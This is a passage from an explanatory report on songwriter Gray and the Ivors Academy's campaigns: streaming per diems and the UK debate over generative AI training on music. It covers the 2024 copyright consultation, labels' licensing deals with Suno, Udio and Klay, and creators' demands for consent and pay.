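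The package was also voluntary. Performers have a legal right to a share of radio income, but songwriters have no legal right to a per diem, so a label could stop offering it. Complete Music Update's *Songwriters to get per diems as part of creator remuneration package* (2025) noted that many independent labels already paid the same minimum streaming royalty across their whole catalogue, including on old contracts. The major labels had always refused to do this. The Council concluded that the majors would never fix the system voluntarily and decided to campaign for changes to copyright law.

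### The threat of regulation

When Radcliffe asked why such a simple idea had taken so long, Gray said songwriters had no power, and nobody in business gives anything up without leverage. He believed the industry feared regulation most. #BrokenRecord and the Academy's #FixStreaming campaign therefore tried to win over the press and MPs to give labels a reason to make concessions. Gray summed up his approach as "policy, public affairs, pressure". He also advised campaigners to be clear about their final aim but very pragmatic about how to reach it.

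Events broadly support his account. The major labels did not answer his letter in 2018, and made their offer only after a parliamentary inquiry, a bill and a regulator's study, in talks that a minister chaired. But labels threatened with a law will tend to give up only what they think avoiding it is worth. Gray said that the working group "wasn't a negotiation", because Bryant had gone to the labels to find out what they would offer, "and this was it". Creators' organisations had little power to demand a better offer, although Bryant did press the labels, and told MPs in a statement published on Parallel Parliament that some of his separate discussions had been "quite difficult".

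The threat of legislation also has to remain believable. In July 2025 Bryant told the BBC that the government would review the package after 12 months and could legislate if it had not improved musicians' pay. Gray also mentioned the review, but said he needed to follow up with the labels himself because some of their staff might not know about the per diems or might worry that the money would come from their own budgets.

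The working group had held its final meeting by December 2025, according to the music publishers' trade body in MPA's *Policy Download* (2025). In April 2026 an MP asked whether the measures were improving session musicians' streaming income. Ian Murray (2026) replied in the government's written answer, *Music*, that the government had set up a "robust process" to monitor the package and would then decide whether to intervene further. He gave no figures for what anyone had received. The 12 months ended in July 2026, but the government does not appear to have published its findings by early December.

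In October 2026, songwriters could still claim per diems for major-label sessions through a link on the Academy's website. Neither the Academy nor the labels appear to have published how many songwriters have used it.

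## Generative AI and copyright: what Gray and his allies have asked for

Gray called AI a threat when the Ivors Academy re-elected him as chair around January 2025. In a statement printed in Music Week's *We need real change*, he said that songwriting was "under sincere threat" and that the music industry "hasn't got its own house in order". He promised to keep pressing the government and the industry until they realised how serious the crisis was.

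The second half of that claim is more about the existing music business than about AI. Prospect's *How can songwriters survive in the age of AI?* (2025) connected it to low streaming pay and to songwriters who still had to cover their own expenses. AI companies that want to license music must deal with the same labels and publishers, so their money will reach songwriters through the kinds of contract Gray had spent five years criticising.

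Gray has said little else in public about AI. In the reported parts of his speech at the May 2025 Ivors, he spoke about fair pay and contract transparency. According to Music Week, he also joked about an algorithm that matches a heartfelt song to somebody's spin session, but he was complaining about streaming recommendations. In 2026 Elton John became the Academy's first president and warned songwriters not to let AI take their music from them. Gray's comment in Dork's *Elton John has become the inaugural President of The Ivors Academy* was about John, not AI.

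The detailed demands come from the Academy, usually through its chief executive, Roberto Neri, and from the Council of Music Makers, an alliance that includes the Academy. Gray helps to lead the Academy and presumably supports these demands, but the wording is not his.

The Council of Music Makers published its first principles on AI in 2023. The Ivors Academy held a summit on the subject that year, according to PRS for Music's *Ivors Academy Global Creators Summit 2023* (2023). In *Five fundamentals for music and AI*, the Council accepted that AI offered opportunities but wanted each music-maker's explicit consent before an AI company trained on licensed music. It also asked lawmakers not to create new exceptions to copyright.

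### How AI companies use music

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or music after learning patterns from existing works. To build a music generator, a developer gathers a very large number of recordings, normally by copying them. The developer uses these to train a neural network, a program made of layers of simple, connected units. Training adjusts the connections until the network can produce convincing new music.

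Copyright matters most when a developer copies music to train a model. Every track contains both a song and a recording, so the developer needs permission from the owners of both unless the law makes an exception. The UK's text and data mining exception lets people copy works for computer analysis, but only for non-commercial research. A company that trains a commercial model in Britain therefore needs licences.

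Many companies train their AI models outside the UK. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that developers in the United States, the EU and Japan can, or argue that they can, train on publicly available works without a licence under certain conditions. British law may offer little protection against a model built abroad. In 2025 the photo agency Getty Images failed to persuade the High Court that Stability AI, which makes an image generator, had infringed its copyright. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that any had taken place in the UK. The case went to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, but Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* warned that the appeal would leave some issues open.

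### The opt-out dispute

On 17 December 2024 the government opened a consultation on changing the law. It offered four options:

- leave copyright law as it was;
- strengthen it, so that AI developers needed a licence in every case;
- create a broad exception for data mining;
- create a broad exception, but let copyright holders opt out, and make developers disclose more about the works they used.

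Ministers preferred the last option, which they said would give both sides certainty and help them grow, according to Music Week's *Music industry voices concerns as UK government launches consultation on copyright*. Developers would have less reason to train their models abroad. Copyright holders who opted out could still sell licences, and greater transparency would help them check whether developers had respected their wishes.

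According to Bird & Bird's *Sound check*, the Academy and the Musicians' Union argued that AI companies would be able to use creators' work without permission, transparency or fair payment. Others in the creative industries objected that the software would then compete directly with the people whose work it was trained on. Many also thought an opt-out would not work in practice.

That last objection is especially strong for songwriters. A novelist might at least mark an authorised ebook as off limits, but a song can exist in dozens of recordings, cover versions and live videos on websites the writer does not control. If it has five writers with different publishers, it is also unclear who would have to object. The government later acknowledged that the technical tools for expressing such choices did not meet every copyright holder's needs, and that some developers did not comply with them.

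Some AI developers and researchers also objected to the plan. They said an opt-out would leave Britain with stricter rules than competing countries, so companies would still have no reason to move their training to Britain.

The government received 11,520 responses. Just 3% of respondents backed its preferred option, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026). This was a clear defeat, but it does not measure public opinion, because most responses came from the creative side and many people used template letters or answers that campaigners supplied.

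The House of Lords tried to add protections for creators to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which dealt mainly with other subjects. The Commons and Lords sent the bill back and forth until they reached a compromise, which Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* (2026) describes. The resulting 2025 Act required the government to publish an economic assessment of the four options and a report on copyright and AI by 18 March 2026. It did not create a copyright exception or require AI companies to disclose their training data.

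### Policy since March 2026

The government published both documents on the day of the deadline. It announced that it no longer preferred an exception with an opt-out, and the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said it now had no preferred option. The report described the evidence on how copyright affects AI development as "limited and uncertain", and the government promised not to change the law until it was confident a reform would work.

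Creators had stopped a proposal they opposed, but had not won the rules they wanted. In *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright*, UK Music welcomed the decision and asked for a law requiring AI companies to keep records detailed enough for copyright holders to identify individual works. The government chose to develop best practice on transparency first. It also declined to intervene in the licensing market for now, leaving labels, publishers and AI companies to settle terms among themselves.

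In a statement to the UK Parliament, the government promised further work on AI copies of people's voices and faces, labelling AI-generated content, creators' control over their work, and support for independent creators. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee had asked for much more that month. According to Wiggin's *AI, copyright and the creative industries*, the committee's recommendations included permanently ruling out an opt-out exception, making transparency mandatory, and protecting creators against harmful AI imitations of their style.

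Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. In August the committee's chair urged him to take up its recommendations in *Why Andy Burnham needs to offer the music industry protections against AI* (Keeley, 2026). His government has so far kept to the cautious policy it inherited. In the petition *Protect creators' rights*, Edward Phelan asked for a law requiring AI developers to disclose the copyright works they train on. The government replied on 27 August that it was considering the idea as part of its review of creators' control, and that any duty to disclose would have to be workable and proportionate.

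By October the work was running late. In the House of Commons letter *AI and copyright* (2026), Caroline Dinenage, chair of the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, asked the creative industries minister, Ian Murray, which minister was now responsible for the subject. She also asked when he would open the consultation on AI copies of people, which the government had planned for the summer. On 30 November, Judi Dench, Cate Blanchett and other actors were still asking for "personality rights" against unauthorised copies, according to Euronews' *Judi Dench and Cate Blanchett among actors urging UK government* (2026).

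The Academy has also lobbied outside Britain. In July 2026 Neri asked the Irish prime minister to use Ireland's presidency of the EU to champion legislation to protect and pay music creators, as Glynn (2026) reported in *The Ivors Academy urges Irish government to use EU presidency*.

### The labels' deals with AI companies

The record industry acted without waiting for Parliament. In 2024 the major labels sued Suno and Udio, two services that generate songs from written prompts, for training on their recordings without permission. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025 and agreed to license music to it. In November Warner settled with both companies and agreed to license music to them. That month Klay, another AI music company, announced licences with all three majors. Klay trains only on licensed music, and its agreements cover the majors' publishing businesses as well as their labels,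 according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Generated Music Poses Legal Quandaries Around Transparency*.

These deals gave the industry much of what it had asked of AI companies, namely permission and payment. The Council of Music Makers wanted to know whether the people who made the music would get the same. Universal had said its Udio deal showed a commitment to "do what's right" by artists and songwriters. In the Council of Music Makers' *Action Required*, the Council told the industry to stop using misleading rhetoric and accept three demands:

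- **Consent:** Music-makers must explicitly opt in before anyone includes their songs or recordings in an AI deal.
- **Control:** They must be able to decide how AI companies use their music, both to train models and in the music those models generate.
- **Compensation:** They must receive a fair share of all AI income, including lump sums, legal settlements and equity, meaning shares in AI companies.

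The third demand is so specific because these kinds of income do not work like royalties. When somebody streams a song, the payment is for that song, and a contract sets how much of it the writer gets. A settlement or a block of shares may cover a whole catalogue, so a writer whose contract grants part of the royalties from one song may not have a clear claim to any of it.

### How a songwriter could be left out

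Suppose a songwriter who does not perform helps write a track for an artist at a major label. The label, which controls the recording, offers it to an AI company and gets the artist's agreement. The label does not need to ask the songwriter, because it is licensing only the recording.

The AI company still needs a licence for the song, but it could train on the track without one. British law does not require it to disclose which works it used, so the songwriter might never find out. Alternatively, the songwriter's publisher could license the song as part of its whole catalogue, relying on broad wording in an old contract. The AI company would then have permission for both copyrights even though nobody had asked the songwriter.

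The second possibility seems more relevant to the Klay deals, since the majors' publishers took part. But a publisher's signature does not prove that each songwriter consented or guarantee a good price. Neri argued in MusicRadar's *If industry solutions fall short* that labels typically negotiate with digital services first, and publishers then compete for a smaller share of what is left. He said the Academy was prepared to seek legislation if the industry did not fix this. Gray had already warned MPs about the conflict of interest at publishers that share an owner with a label, and the same conflict could arise in AI licensing.

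The European Composer and Songwriter Alliance wants songs and recordings to earn the same from AI, according to a statement published by CIAM, an international council of music creators. In 2021, recordings received about 55% of streaming revenue and songs 15%. If AI companies paid in the same proportions, songs would get about £21 of every £100 paid for both, compared with £50 under equal terms.

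The labels reply that taking part is voluntary. When Warner announced its agreement with Suno, it said artists and songwriters would control whether new AI-generated music used their names, voices and compositions. That is a substantial protection against imitation, but it may not let a songwriter keep an existing song out of the training data, which is why the Council asks for control over both training and output.

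The choice to opt in is also of limited use to artists who do not know what they are agreeing to. Manatt's *What UMG's AI Partnerships with Udio and Stability AI Mean for Artists* was cautiously optimistic about Universal's deals, but said artists needed to understand how they would be paid before opting in. Complete Music Update (2026) reported that the majors sometimes tell creators to set aside difficult questions about consent and pay while new business models develop. Creators' groups think this is the best time to settle those questions, because they believe labels designed the streaming business in their own interests without consulting anyone else.

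In June 2026 several of these groups published an open letter, which appears in EMMA's *Artists And Songwriters Must Not Be Pressured Into AI Deals*. They objected to "default opt-ins", which enrol people automatically and so work as opt-outs in practice. They also said that labels and publishers should not make consent a condition of a new contract, or penalise anyone who refuses. A young songwriter offered a first publishing deal may find it hard to reject an AI clause, even if it is labelled an opt-in.

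The companies have kept most terms of the 2025 deals private, so outsiders cannot tell how much money there is or how it is divided. The evidence above does not show that the deals have left songwriters unpaid. The Council's case for transparency is therefore stronger than any claim about what a particular deal has cost songwriters.

### The evidence of harm

In Record of the Day's *Impact of Gen AI on the music industry*, Neri said that songwriters and media composers faced losing nearly a quarter of their income by 2028. This matches a late 2024 forecast by CISAC, the international confederation of collecting societies, that about a quarter of music creators' income would be at risk by that year. CISAC also expected AI-generated tracks to account for about 20% of streaming revenue by 2028, according to Prospect.

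CISAC's members, which include PRS, collect money for songwriters and have an interest in stronger copyright. The forecast may still be right, but it is a projection of what might happen without new protections, and "at risk" is a weaker claim than "lost".

Figures from the streaming service Deezer suggest a slower start. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026), Deezer reported that it was receiving nearly 90,000 wholly AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new uploads on peak days. These tracks made up only 1% to 3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of their streams were fraudulent. At that rate, genuine streams of AI-generated tracks would make up less than 0.5% of all streams.

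AI has added a great deal of music to the supply but has so far attracted little of the audience. AI music would have to grow very quickly to reach 20% of streaming revenue by 2028. But Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so they may do better on services that do not. Fraudulent plays can also hurt musicians, because under pro-rata payment they reduce everyone else's royalties unless the service detects them and withholds payment.

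Streaming data also misses commissioned music, which may be the easiest work to replace. A company that generates background music for an advert instead of hiring a composer need not upload it to Deezer. Keeley wrote that AI content was already undercutting paid commissions. This would matter to media composers, whom Neri included in his warning. Gray has also worked as a media composer. Deezer's figures are good evidence that listeners have not abandoned human musicians, but they do not measure how many commissions composers have lost.

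A separate complaint does not depend on lost sales. A company that copies a song for training without a legally required licence avoids paying the copyright holders, even if nobody plays the music it generates. Neri put AI companies' potential gain from such unlicensed copying at €4 billion.

### AI as a songwriter's tool

Some musicians think their representatives focus too much on the threat from AI. At the 2026 Ivors the American songwriter Linda Perry, who wrote Christina Aguilera's "Beautiful", said that songwriters should "embrace" AI. The singer James Blunt agreed that it could do good in music, according to the Irish Examiner's *Linda Perry says songwriters should 'embrace' artificial intelligence* (2026).

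Thoroughly Good's *Ivors Classical Awards 2025* (2025) makes a similar criticism of the ceremony, where Gray and Julian Nott of the PRS Members' Council gave the welcome speeches. The reviewer wondered whether the rhetoric risked demonising technology, and wanted to hear more about what composers could do with it. Gray's reminders that "Art is how we survive" and "Music doesn't just arrive" seemed to the reviewer like preaching to the choir. However, neither remark mentions AI, and the Council's written demands concern permission and payment, not a ban.

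Nott also announced that PRS would not pay royalties to a machine or its owner for AI-generated music, but would accept work by people who used AI to help them, a distinction the reviewer welcomed. A composer who tried out harmonies with an AI tool could still collect royalties, while someone who generated thousands of finished tracks could not.

Ministers want to make a similar distinction in copyright law. Since 1988 the UK has protected some works that a computer creates without a human author. In March 2026 the government proposed removing this protection while continuing to protect works that people create with AI's help.

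The distinction is easy to apply at the extremes, but many songs will fall in between. A writer might generate a melody, change a few notes and add their own words. PRS would have to decide whether that was enough human work, and would often depend on the writer to admit what the software had done. The reviewer asked which composer would dare to admit it first, and whether anyone else could tell.
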